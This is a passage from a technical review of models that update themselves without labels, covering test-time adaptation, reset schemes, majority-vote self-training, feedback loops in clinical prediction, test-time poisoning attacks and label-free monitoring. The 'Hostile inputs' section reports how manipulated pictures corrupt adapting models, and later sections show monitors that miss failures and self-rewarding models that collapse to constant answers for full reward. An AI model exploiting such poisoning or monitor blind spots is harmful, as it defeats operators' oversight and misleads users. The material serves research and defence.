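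Evidence from language models supports the same explanation. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (Luo, Li and Ghanem, 2026) examined models that store information in their weights while in use. Updating on their own generated text made the models worse at predicting independent text written by people, although the same kind of update could help when the text was real. When a frozen copy of the model generated the training text instead, more than 98% of the damage disappeared in the two smaller models. In a comparison of single updates, the model became better at predicting the text it had just learned from and worse at predicting new real text. The harm came from letting each update change the source of the next training example, not from updating itself.

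### Resetting when predictions narrow

Lim and colleagues tried to reset only when necessary and to keep part of what the model had learned. A collapsing model gives more and more pictures the same few classes, so they measure how concentrated its predictions are. For each batch, they average the logits over all pictures, turn the averages into probabilities q_c with softmax, and compute

C = Σ_c q_c · ln q_c

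Concentration, C, is the negative of the entropy of the average prediction over a batch. With 1,000 classes, C is −6.9 if the probability is spread evenly across all of them, −0.7 if two classes share it equally, and 0 if one class has all of it. The system compares C with a moving average of its earlier values and resets as soon as C is higher. On the hard version of CCC, the absolute correlation between C and the accuracy of a collapsing ETA model was 0.88.

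The reset begins at the output end of the network, because earlier studies found that damage from wrong labels starts there. It restores the original weights in at least half of the layers, and in more if C is far above its average. A penalty then pulls the weights that seemed important on earlier pictures back towards their adapted values.

The table shows results on CCC when Lim and colleagues added resets to ROID, a method that continually mixes the original weights into the updated ones.

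| Model and method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, unchanged | 33.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| ROID | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
| ROID with periodic resets | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
| ROID with selective resets | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |
| ViT-B/16, unchanged | 54.9% | 41.7% | 14.8% |
| ROID | 60.9% | 52.2% | 14.3% |
| ROID with periodic resets | 60.6% | 51.7% | 25.7% |
| ROID with selective resets | 61.5% | 53.6% | 28.1% |

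Selective resets were best in every column. On the medium benchmark, the transformer classified about 118 more pictures per 1,000 correctly with them than when left unchanged. Periodic resets achieved most of that gain, and selective resets scored between 0.9 and 2.4 points higher than periodic resets on the transformer. The largest improvement, on the hard benchmark with the ResNet-50, still left 78% of the answers wrong.

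Many individual resets lowered accuracy. Lim and colleagues compared accuracy over the ten batches before and after each reset, and found that about 38% of selective resets lowered it, by 2.5 points on average. About 40% of periodic resets were harmful, lowering accuracy by an average of 11.6 points, while the helpful ones raised it by 4.3. The average periodic reset therefore lowered accuracy by about two points in the short term, and was worthwhile only because it prevented a later collapse. Recovery from a harmful reset took an average of 214 batches with periodic resets and 32 with selective ones.

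The method also needs reasonably large batches. On the easy benchmark, accuracy with selective resets was 25.6% with four pictures per batch and 6.5% with two, both below the unchanged ResNet-50's 33.9%. With single pictures, all the continual methods were close to guessing. Lim and colleagues suggest storing pictures until there are enough for an update. On ViT-Tiny, a very small transformer, every version of ROID scored 0.1% on the hard benchmark, with or without resets.

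A classifier can give almost every input the same label without having collapsed. If a herd of deer spends the evening in front of a wildlife camera, a working classifier correctly labels every picture "deer". Lim and colleagues acknowledge that a system without labels cannot distinguish this from collapse. Their moving average adjusts to streams that are always lopsided, and their method still did best when pictures of the same class tended to arrive together. They also argue that an unnecessary reset does little harm. In one experiment, a lower threshold caused more resets in a model that seemed to be adapting correctly, and accuracy rose. This suggests that the updates were doing damage before there was any clear sign of it.

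### What resetting gives up

Periodic resets discard all updates, good and bad, because the system cannot tell them apart. Selective resets keep the updates to layers near the input because damage usually starts near the output. The penalty that restores important weights comes closer to judging individual changes, but it estimates importance from the gradients of the same unsupervised objective that drives the updates. A weight that strongly affects the model's confidence may still have moved in the wrong direction.

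Resets also limit what a system can learn from experience. If a factory installs a new camera, a model with periodic resets has to adapt to it again after every reset. Selective resets did better when Lim and colleagues repeated a sequence of four severe corruptions 20 times. With periodic resets, ROID's accuracy was 35.6% on the first pass and 35.8% on the last. With selective resets, it rose from 35.7% to 43.0%, and without any resets, from 35.3% to 38.0%. The result with selective resets is the best evidence that an unsupervised model can keep improving, but the stream only repeated the same four corruptions and 20,000 pictures.

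No method of this kind can correct for concept drift. If the factory tightens its definition of a defect, the original weights, the frozen teacher and the model's current predictions all reflect the old definition. Neither adapting nor resetting the model can introduce the new one, which has to come from labels or another external check.

All the resets and frozen teachers rely on a trusted reference, the model that engineers trained and tested with labels before release. An operator can run that model alongside the adapted one and compare their answers. Lim and colleagues treat the rate of disagreement as a sign of how far the images have moved from the training data, and when the rate is high they strengthen the pull towards earlier weights. The rate does not show which model is right. The two should disagree often after a helpful adaptation to fog, when the original makes many mistakes,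 but they also disagree often after a collapse, when the adapted model makes them. Statistical alarms based on an adapting model's own outputs face a similar difficulty. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines it in forecasting models, and some of those models diverged on weather data.

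## Contaminated training signals: self-graded answers, altered outcomes and hostile inputs

A frozen teacher or a periodic reset limits damage because the model's own updates cannot alter it. More generally, the evidence used to update a model should be independent of that model and of anyone who wants to mislead it. The evidence loses this independence if the model grades its own answers, if the model's predictions change the outcomes later used as its labels, or if an attacker chooses some of the inputs the model learns from.

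### Learning from a majority vote

A language model can give different answers to the same question because it picks each token partly at random. Its most common answer is usually a better guess than a single sampled answer. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's most common answer out of 64 as the pseudo-label for each unlabelled question. Answers that match the pseudo-label get a reward of 1, and all others get 0. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the weights to make rewarded answers more likely.

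Suppose a model is asked what percentage of its original price a coat costs after a 20% cut followed by a 20% increase. The right answer is 96, but 100 is a tempting mistake. Out of ten sampled answers, six are 100, three are 96 and one is 80. The majority vote is 100, so training rewards the six answers of 100 and makes the model less likely to answer 96.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) calculated where this leads. If training ran to its optimum on one vote, the share p of answers that match the majority would become

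p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the previous model. Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), whether or not that answer is right. With β = 1, the coat question develops as follows.

| Rounds of training | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share answering 100 (wrong) | 60% | 80% | 92% | 97% |
| Share answering 96 (right) | 30% | 15% | 6% | 2% |

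Real training steps go only part of the way towards these values. The wrong answer does not need a large initial lead. *When Models Judge Themselves* (2026), a study of image-and-text models, reports that even a slight early advantage can grow over later rounds.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error in majority voting. A small sample may miss the model's most common answer, and taking more votes reduces that risk. The most common answer may also be wrong, in which case more votes make a wrong result more likely. If a question has two possible answers and the model is right 40% of the time, the majority is right in 32% of cases with 5 votes, 15% with 25 and 2% with 101. A wrong majority can be as large as a right one, so the model generally cannot identify it without outside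 evidence.

Majority votes are also least reliable on the problems where the model has most to learn. *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026) examined problems on which a model's attempts often disagreed. Even when at least half of the attempts at a problem agreed, the majority answer was right only 69% of the time.

### Large gains in short runs

Despite this risk, training on votes can work very well. Zuo and colleagues trained a model on each benchmark's questions, without the answers, and then tested it on the same questions. The table shows the accuracy of single answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small and now old mathematics model.

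| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 competition problems) | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| AMC (easier competition problems) | 35.6% | 68.1% |
| MATH-500 | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.1% | 27.7% |

Some improvement is expected, because training makes single answers resemble the vote, which was already more accurate. But on MATH-500, a vote among 64 of the original model's answers was right 66.4% of the time, and the trained model's single answers were considerably more accurate than that.

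Zuo and colleagues explain part of this with what they call a "lucky hit", in which a wrong pseudo-label still produces the correct reward. On AIME 2024, only 37% of the first pseudo-labels were right, yet 92% of the rewards matched those that true labels would have given. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them also differed from the wrong pseudo-label and correctly received a reward of 0.

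The 92% figure makes the signal look better than it is. Suppose that out of 20 answers, three share the same wrong value, one is right, and the other 16 are all wrong in different ways. The vote correctly gives those 16 answers a reward of 0, so 80% of the rewards are correct. But it gives a reward of 1 to the three matching wrong answers and 0 to the right one.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers a better explanation. A model learns from many questions at once, and at practical batch sizes a question's own reward accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong vote therefore matters mainly if the errors on different questions push the weights in the same direction. A hundred equal pushes in unrelated directions largely cancel out, leaving a total about 10 times the size of one push, while a hundred in the same direction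 add up to 100 times.

Wilson and colleagues compared the updates from majority votes with those from true labels in five models. After they corrected for sampling noise, the two pointed in the same direction. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong for 76 questions. For 82% of these, the update from the whole batch still made right answers more likely, to a first approximation. Randomly reversing up to 30% of the correct rewards preserved the direction of the update, but reversing the same share by a rule common to all questions destroyed it.

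The same problem arose with the red-coated dogs, where errors with a common cause all moved the image classifier the same way. If a language model misunderstands percentages in general, its wrong votes on hundreds of price questions will reinforce one another. The comparison also covers only single updates. When Wilson and colleagues trained two copies of a model to the end, the copy trained on true labels produced more accurate votes on new problems.

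### Breakdown in longer runs

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, 2025) ran the same kind of training for longer and on larger problem sets. They also used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 16 problems per step and 32 answers to each, and tested the model on competition problems outside the training set. At its peak, self-training roughly doubled the original model's accuracy. On two of the three training sets, it matched the best results of training with true labels.

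The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 mostly harder problems. At first, accuracy rose as fast as it did with true labels, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the model trained with true labels kept improving. As accuracy fell, the reward that the model gave itself suddenly jumped, because the model had begun to produce nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Answers that never vary always agree with the majority, so they earn full reward. This failure resembles that of the image classifier that labels every picture "fox" with complete certainty.

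In a study of a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues found the same rise and fall in accuracy with five kinds of self-generated reward, including majority votes and low entropy. The training settings affected when accuracy fell, but it eventually fell under nearly all of them. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. To see what the model was learning, they trained it on 25 problems one at a time, with a reward for low entropy. In 22 cases, the model only became more certain of its original answer, right or wrong. Its answer changed from wrong to right in two cases and from right to wrong in one.

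Small training sets hide this weakness. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, it settled on one answer per problem and its accuracy stayed high. They suggest that training then stops by itself, because all the answers to a problem get the same reward and the model has nothing left to learn from. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the model's answers still differ. The benchmarks in *TTRL* had at most 500 problems, so its results could not show what happens to a deployed model that gets new questions every day.

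*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov, 2026) describes a method that did more than make the model more certain. Accuracy rose by up to 12 points, and the trained model solved some problems that it had failed in 32 earlier attempts. Here too, part of the training signal comes from a frozen copy of the model, which is shown a solution that reached the majority answer and then guides the training token by token.

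### Ways to keep self-training stable

Frozen labels also worked for Shafayat and colleagues, who collected majority votes once, from the original model, and trained on them throughout. Accuracy stayed stable and was about as high as with constantly updated votes. Training on only the easiest third of the problems also delayed the breakdown considerably, even when they identified easy problems by the size of the majority instead of true labels. Another remedy was to stop training before the breakdown. A labelled set of 1% of the DAPO problems was enough to find when accuracy peaked, though this reintroduces the outside labels that self-training was meant to replace.

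*Co-rewarding* (2025) attributes the breakdown to rewards that come from a single view of each problem, and adds supervision from other views, such as a rephrased version of the question. This should help if the model has misread the question. It would not help in the coat example if the model treats a 20% increase as cancelling a 20% cut, because it would make the same error however the question was phrased.

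Another approach rewards variety so that less common answers survive. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, prove that a variety reward that treats all answers alike leaves their order of popularity unchanged. Such a reward can keep "96" among the model's answers but cannot move it ahead of "100". In their tests on MATH-500, a bonus for rare answers raised the chance that at least one of 32 answers was right but lowered the accuracy of single answers compared with ordinary majority-vote training. This could be worthwhile if an external check can later pick out the right answer, which is possible only if the model still gives it.

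An external check can also correct the vote before training. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), evidence from a tool can overturn a popular wrong answer. A calculator would be enough for the coat example. He and colleagues favour rewards from compilers, proof checkers and simulators, whose reliability does not depend on the model they check. These checks exist mainly for code, mathematics and other tasks with a definite test.

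### Training on generated data

A model can also learn from the output of earlier models without any vote or reward, for instance when developers train it on web text that includes writing by language models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained each generation of a model on the output of the previous one. Rare content disappeared first, and later generations produced an increasingly narrow and distorted version of the original data.

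Chance alone can cause this loss. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 sentences, and each new model learns from 1,000 sentences written by the last one. The first set has a 37% chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) of omitting the fact. Once a set omits it, no later model can learn it. The fact has about an 84% chance of being gone after ten generations, even if every model perfectly reproduces the frequencies in its training set.

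Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that this result depends on throwing the old data away. If developers keep the original data and add each generation's output to it, the decline stops. The difference is easiest to see in linear regression, which fits a straight-line relation to noisy data. If each generation's data replace the last, the error after n generations is n times the error of the first. If the data accumulate, the newest generation makes up a smaller and smaller share of the total, and the error is at most

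1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π² / 6 ≈ 1.64

times the error of the first generation, however many follow.

The reply is convincing for information in the original data, which act as a fixed reference, like the frozen votes. But a model cannot learn from them about anything that has changed since, and developers have to know which data are original. Shafayat and colleagues consider it an open question how far these findings apply to reinforcement learning, where the model's answers determine rewards instead of serving as text to imitate.

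### When a correct warning looks false

Labels from outside the model may not be independent either, because acting on a prediction can change the outcome. Suppose a hospital model warns staff about patients whose estimated risk of deterioration is at least 30%. Without early treatment, 60 of 100 patients in group A will deteriorate, compared with 20 of 100 in group B. The model estimates both risks correctly and warns staff about everyone in group A. Staff treat these patients and prevent three quarters of the cases of deterioration.

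| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Events if no one acts on the warnings | 60 | 20 |
| Events in the hospital's records | 15 | 20 |
| Risk according to a model retrained on the records | 15% | 20% |

The warnings prevented 45 events, but 85 of the 100 look like false alarms in the records. A model retrained on these records rates the sicker group as lower risk than the healthier one and warns about neither. If staff rely on it, group A's 60 events return. The next retrained model would then learn the true risks again, and the cycle could repeat.

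If r is the risk without treatment, staff act on a share a of the warnings, and treatment prevents a share e of the events, the recorded risk is

r · (1 − a · e)

More effective warnings therefore produce more misleading labels. New labels cause the problem here, unlike in the factory example of concept drift, where new labels would have solved it.

In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, Vaid and colleagues (2023) estimated the size of this effect by simulating the use of prediction models on data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often clinicians followed the models and how well the treatment worked. They set the threshold of a model that predicted death so that it caught 90% of deaths. After one retraining on the altered outcomes, its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly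 left unflagged, fell by between 9% and 39%.

One model can also contaminate the data of another. Vaid and colleagues found that the specificity of their model for predicting death was 8% to 15% lower when they trained it after a model for kidney injury was already in use. When both models were in use simultaneously, each reduced the effective accuracy of the other by 1% to 28%. The researchers found no updating strategy that worked in every case.

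These are simulations, and hospitals rarely know in advance how often staff will follow a model's advice or how much doing so will help. Kopanitsa's field study cannot fill this gap, because its four models were never updated on outcomes they had changed.

Vaid and colleagues suggest recording when clinicians use a model. Engineers can then at least separate patients whose treatment followed a warning from the rest, but they still cannot tell what would have happened to the treated patients without the warning. To measure that directly, a hospital would have to withhold the warnings for a random group, which is hard to justify if staff believe that the warnings save lives. Nash and colleagues propose random second readings of normal X-rays, which avoid this problem because they add a check without withholding anything from the patient.

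A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. Suppose a model predicts that 100 patients will die despite treatment, but 20 would survive if treated. If doctors stop treatment for all 100 because of the prediction, all of them die. The model's recorded accuracy on this group is then 100% instead of 80%, and retraining makes it more certain about similar patients.

### Hostile inputs

An attacker can exploit a model that learns from its users. A manipulated picture given to an ordinary classifier affects only the answer to that picture, but one given to a classifier that uses test-time adaptation (TTA) can also change the answers other people get.

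Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, tested this on batches of 200 pictures. On ImageNet-C at medium severity, 20 hostile pictures in a batch raised the error rate on the other pictures, which no one had altered, from 48% to 79%. The model only recomputed its normalisation for each batch, which avoids gradual collapse but still lets the pictures in a batch influence one another. With Tent, the error rate rose from 45% to 75%.

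Attacks on a single picture needed fewer hostile inputs. Ten in a batch of 200 made the model give the target picture the attacker's chosen wrong label in at least 92% of trials, for all six adaptation methods. A version designed to avoid notice, which used 40 hostile pictures per batch, succeeded more than 75% of the time on CIFAR-10-C and lowered accuracy on the other pictures by only about two points.

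These attackers knew the model's current weights and could see the other users' pictures. In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, Cong, He and colleagues (2023) studied attackers who could see neither the weights nor the model's answers, but knew what kind of data it had been trained on. Ten hostile pictures lowered one adapting model's accuracy from 76.2% to 41.8%. When hostile pictures made up a tenth of the stream, accuracy fell by about 6 points.

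Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argued that the 2023 studies had overstated the danger. In their setup, the attacker knows the original model but not its current weights, cannot see other users' pictures, and must send hostile pictures while other people are using the service. They repeated several existing attacks under these limits and added two of their own. The table shows error rates on other users' pictures from CIFAR-10-C at the highest corruption severity. The unchanged model's error rate was 43.8%.

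| Adaptation method | No attack | Strongest existing attack | Stronger of the two new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 19.7% | 33.8% | 73.9% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 23.4% | 45.2% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 18.3% | 18.1% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 19.1% | 19.1% |

The results only partly support the claim that the danger was overstated. Existing attacks became much weaker, and neither old nor new ones did much damage to CoTTA or ROID. But the new attacks made Tent far worse than a model that never adapts, and even EATA lost its whole advantage. On ImageNet-C, however, the strongest attack raised Tent's error rate from 63.5% to 78.0%, still below the 82.1% of the model that never adapts.

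Su and colleagues also added defences one at a time to plain entropy minimisation. With no defences, the two new attacks produced error rates of 54% and 74%. Skipping uncertain pictures lowered these to 46% and 36%. Training the model to give consistent answers to altered versions of each picture lowered them to 24% and 20%. An averaged teacher brought both to about 20%, close to the rate without an attack. An operator who adopts an averaged teacher for security still needs protection against gradual collapse.

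Other defences had mixed results. Wu and colleagues combined the normalisation values from the current batch with values stored during training, which an attacker cannot change. Using this method with a base model trained to resist manipulated pictures reduced the success rate of attacks on a single picture to about 20% when a batch contained 20 hostile pictures. They warn that attacks using more hostile pictures could still succeed. Cong and colleagues tried four defences and found none effective.

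Vision transformers with layer normalisation avoid part of the problem because they compute these values within each picture, but users still share any weights that the model updates. An operator could keep a separate adapted copy for each user, but each copy would have fewer pictures to learn from, and adaptation often fails with very small batches.

### What accuracy and confidence reveal

Measuring accuracy on held-out labelled questions can show that self-training has broken down. Confidence is misleading, because the model's answers agree more as they get worse. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that a rising internal reward can hide several kinds of failure. A wrong majority on a single question is harder to notice, because it barely affects average accuracy and the model grows more certain just as it would if the answer were right.

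Altered outcomes move recorded accuracy in the wrong direction, lowering it when warnings prevent harm and raising it when predictions cause harm. The model's confidence does not correct for this, because a retrained model can be perfectly calibrated to the altered records. In the hospital example, the retrained model's estimate of 15% for group A matches the recorded rate exactly, but the risk without treatment is 60%.

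An operator who regularly obtains labels for a sample of ordinary users' pictures can detect a broad attack as a drop in accuracy. An attack on one chosen picture may lower average accuracy by only two points, which is easy to mistake for normal variation. The model's wrong answer for that picture may also have high confidence, because the attack makes the wrong class more probable. To catch the error, someone would have to check that answer against outside evidence.

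## Monitoring an updating model without labels

The fourth premise of autonomous correction is that a monitor can detect a failing correction loop without labels. An updating model needs such a monitor more than a fixed model does, because its updates can make it worse.

Two hypothetical factories, in Leeds and Turin, use the same classifier to sort photographs of parts into "sound" and "defective". Both receive the same 1,000 photographs. Leeds still uses the definition of a defect that the classifier learned, and 900 of the answers are right. Turin now counts short scratches as defects. This changes the true class of 300 parts that the classifier would otherwise have gotten right, so only 600 answers are right there.

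A monitor without labels receives the same photographs, answers and confidence scores from both factories, so it must calculate the same accuracy for both. The true accuracy is 60% in Turin and 90% in the other factory. An estimate of 90% is therefore 30 points too high for Turin. An estimate of 75% keeps the larger of the two errors as small as possible, but it is still 15 points off in both places. More unlabelled photographs would not help, because the factories define a defect differently and the photographs don't show which definition applies.

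### What accuracy estimates have to assume

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this result. Let p_s(x, y) be the distribution of labelled data before deployment and p_t(x) the distribution of new inputs. Suppose an engineer knows both exactly, which never happens in practice. The engineer can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data if and only if these distributions and the assumptions about the shift leave only one possible p_t(y|x), the distribution of labels given each new input. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier for the new data.

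An engineer can estimate a model's accuracy on new data without new labels if either of two common assumptions holds. Under covariate shift, p(y|x) stays the same, so the engineer can weight each old labelled example by p_t(x) / p_s(x), where s denotes the old data and t the new, and calculate accuracy on the weighted examples. This works only if the new inputs are of kinds that also occurred in the old data. Under label shift, p(x|y) stays the same, and the weights are p_t(y) / p_s(y).

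The covariate-shift and label-shift assumptions can give different accuracy estimates for the same pictures. Suppose a classifier calls every animal with a red coat a fox and every other animal a dog. The old data contain 500 foxes, 450 of them red, and 500 dogs, 100 of them red, so the classifier is 85% accurate. In the new pictures, 76% of the animals are red. Under covariate shift, 82% of red animals are still foxes and 89% of the others are still dogs, which gives an accuracy of about 84%. Under label shift, 90% of foxes and 20% of dogs are still red, so foxes must now make up 80% of the animals, and accuracy is 88%. Both assumptions fit the new pictures perfectly. Garg and colleagues conclude that no method of estimating accuracy without labels can work for every kind of shift.

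*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods for estimating performance commonly assume that p(y|x) does not change. The change in Turin violates that assumption.

### Estimating accuracy from a confidence threshold

Garg and colleagues also propose a practical estimator, average thresholded confidence (ATC). The engineer chooses a confidence threshold so that, among labelled pictures from before deployment, the share below the threshold equals the classifier's error rate. If the classifier gets 900 of 1,000 labelled pictures right, 900 of them should exceed the threshold. If only 780 of 1,000 new pictures exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 78%.

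The estimate is exact whenever the number of right answers below the threshold equals the number of wrong answers above it, so the threshold doesn't have to identify individual errors. The estimate becomes inaccurate when a shift makes these numbers unequal, for example by producing many high-confidence errors.

The table shows the average difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, for a convolutional network after temperature scaling. This version of ATC uses entropy instead of maximum softmax probability (MSP). In the last two rows, the classes stay the same but contain new subgroups, as when a classifier learns the class "dog" from some breeds and is then tested on others.

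| Shift | Average confidence | Disagreement between two models | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, artificial corruptions | 8.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Satellite pictures | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Living things, new subgroups | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new subgroups | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC was the best of the three in every row, and an error of less than 5 points would be good enough for many operators. But an operator can't tell from unlabelled pictures which row applies, and an average error of 18 points could hide most of a serious failure.

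Updating the model can also make its estimated accuracy misleading. If the model collapsed and labeled every picture "fox" with complete certainty, all its answers would be above the original threshold, and its estimated accuracy would be 100%.

### An alarm that allows continuous checking

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, set themselves a narrower task than estimating accuracy. Their monitor raises an alarm when a model's error rate has risen above a limit, and they prove a bound on the chance of a false alarm. They measure failure by the running risk, the average error rate since deployment:

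R̄_t = (1/t) Σ_k R_k

Here R_k is the error rate of the model version in use at step k, and R̄_t is the average of these rates up to step t. An alarm is justified once R̄_t exceeds R_0 + ε, where R_0 is the original model's error rate before deployment and ε is a tolerance, usually 5 percentage points in the tests. After a long period of low error, the average responds slowly to a rise in errors. If a model is wrong 20% of the time for 1,000 steps and 40% of the time afterwards, the average takes about 333 further steps to pass 25%.

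The monitor has to check repeatedly, but an ordinary confidence interval is designed for a single planned check. A 95% interval misses the true value 5% of the time at one check, and over 20 independent checks the chance of at least one miss is 64%. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals wide enough that, with a chosen probability, all of them contain the true value, however long the monitoring lasts. The operator can then check after every batch and stop at any time, but the margin at each check is wider.

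With labels, the monitor would compute a lower bound on the running risk directly. Without them, Schirmer and colleagues use the model's uncertainty, 1 − MSP, as a stand-in for error. They flag an answer when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. For any set of answers,

share wrong = share flagged − share flagged but right + share wrong but not flagged

Only the share flagged is visible in deployment. They take the share flagged but right from stored, labelled pictures and leave out the missed errors altogether. This gives a lower bound on the running risk:

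B_t = average share flagged so far − share flagged but right in the stored data

The bound is valid if, on average, the share of deployment answers that are flagged but correct is no larger than the same share in the stored data plus the share of errors that go unflagged in deployment.

Finally, the monitor allows for chance in both quantities. It computes a lower confidence sequence L_t for B_t and an upper limit U for R_0, and raises the alarm when

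L_t > U + ε

If the assumption holds, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the error probabilities chosen for the two limits. In the experiments, this upper bound was 20%. With 1,000 stored pictures, the paper's formula puts U about 6 percentage points above the measured error rate, so L_t has to exceed that rate by about 11 points before the alarm goes off.

### What the guarantee covers

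Suppose a classifier gets 800 of 1,000 stored pictures right, and the threshold flags 140 of its 200 errors and 80 of its right answers. If the threshold flags 400 of every 1,000 new pictures, the bound on the error rate is 40% − 8%, or 32%. If we ignore the margins for chance, this exceeds the 25% limit and the alarm goes off.

The true error rate can exceed the operator's limit long before the bound does. If the threshold continues to flag 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, the share flagged reaches the 33% needed for an alarm only when the true error rate reaches 38%. The monitor therefore raises no alarm when the error rate is above the operator's 25% limit but below 38%.

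The assumption fails when the threshold flags far more right answers than it used to. Missed errors make it easier to satisfy, because they count toward the side of the inequality that is allowed to be larger. A monitor that flags nothing therefore satisfies the assumption and never raises an alarm. In Turin, the new definition turns right answers into errors without changing what the monitor flags, so an assumption that holds in Leeds also holds there, and the monitor raises no more alarms at 60% accuracy than at 90%. The proof limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch a failure, or do so within a given time.

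### Tests, including a deliberate collapse

The monitor detected most of the failures in tests by Schirmer and colleagues. They tried it with several adaptation methods, including Tent and CoTTA, on ImageNet, school yearbook portraits and satellite images. Under the most severe noise on ImageNet, a vision transformer triggered the alarm within 25 batches of 32 images, whichever method was updating it. The alarm also went off on yearbook portraits taken after the training period. It did not go off on ordinary ImageNet images or on the satellite images, where the error rate rose but remained within the limit.

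When the noise increased gradually, the model took longer to pass the limit with Tent. The label-free alarm went off soon after the one that used true labels. A simpler monitor, which treated average uncertainty as the error rate, missed the failure in all but one comparison. It also raised a false alarm for CoTTA on ordinary ImageNet images.

Schirmer and colleagues used the true labels to check their assumption. It held at most steps for models that adapted, with slight violations early in some streams. For a model that never adapted, the assumption failed throughout the severe-noise test.

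To induce a collapse, they ran Tent with a learning rate of 0.1 on mildly noisy pictures. They raised the tolerance to 20 points so that the noise alone wouldn't trigger the alarm. After a few updates the model gave every picture the same class, and the alarm went off shortly afterwards. With a suitable learning rate, the predictions stayed varied and the alarm didn't go off. The slow declines that Press and colleagues observed over thousands of updates would be a harder test than this sudden, total collapse, especially for a measure that averages over the whole past.

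### Is the monitor circular?

A monitor can detect a model's collapse from the model's own confidence, but a fixed threshold would fail because Tent lowers the model's uncertainty over time. Schirmer and colleagues therefore run the model on the stored labelled pictures after every update and choose the threshold that best separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

These labels probably explain why the collapse was detected. A model that gives every picture the same class gets almost all the stored pictures wrong, so the best threshold flags nearly everything. The operator could notice the collapse more directly by tracking accuracy on the stored pictures. The recalibration also takes a lot of computation, because with 1,000 stored pictures and batches of 32, the model processes about 31 stored pictures for each new one. A set of 100 worked almost as well, with a slight delay when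 the noise increased gradually.

Recalibration resolves the objection for changes in the model but not for changes in the world, because the stored pictures show old conditions and have old labels. A model may stay accurate on them while failing on new pictures, or lose some accuracy on them while adapting well to fog.

The choice of stand-in also matters. For two methods that adapt only the final layer, uncertainty barely separated right answers from wrong ones, and the alarm failed under severe shift. The distance between an image's features and the nearest class prototype worked better. Schirmer and colleagues could tell because they had labels for the shifted images. They acknowledge that checking their assumption also requires labels from the test stream.

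Monitoring can be circular even when labels arrive. *The Premise Is the Problem* examines models that forecast 96 steps ahead, where the true values eventually become available. The same forecast errors drive both the model updates and the alarm. If the errors are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the alarm has at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely, but on ordinary data it went off in all 135 runs.

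One reason for false alarms is that consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 target values, so their errors are similar. In a simulation without any real change, this overlap alone raised the number of runs with an alarm from 2 or 3 out of 60 to 58 or 59. The problem also occurred with models that were never updated. False alarms were harmful because each one triggered an automatic response. Removing one part of that response, a reset of the updating method's estimate of its own uncertainty, cut the number of runs with runaway errors from 60 to 1 out of 450.

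Adaptation can also hide a change. Another kind of alarm detected a lasting shift in the data within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs when it used the frozen model's errors, but in none when it used the adapting model's errors. The lack of alarms was partly reasonable, because the adapting model usually absorbed such changes and then made smaller errors than the frozen one. On weather data, however, its errors after a change were 2 to 323 times as large. A frozen copy is therefore useful for monitoring as well as for resets, but measuring its errors requires labels.

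### A second model as monitor

A separate model might detect errors that are not apparent from the deployed model's confidence. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) trains such a model to predict the deployed model's errors. The paper acknowledges that without labels, it is hard to know whether the alarm is reliable after a shift, even if the error-predicting model performs well on familiar data.

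Another approach is to estimate a model's error rate by counting how often it disagrees with a second model, but the two may make the same mistakes. Suppose each model is wrong on 300 of 1,000 pictures. They give the same wrong answer on 200 of these, and their other errors fall on different pictures. They then disagree on 200 pictures, so the estimated error rate is 20% when the true rate is 30%. In the experiments by Garg and colleagues, the two models had the same design and training data and differed only in the randomness of training. Estimates based on their disagreement were off by 24 to 30 percentage points on the two sets of new subgroups in the table.

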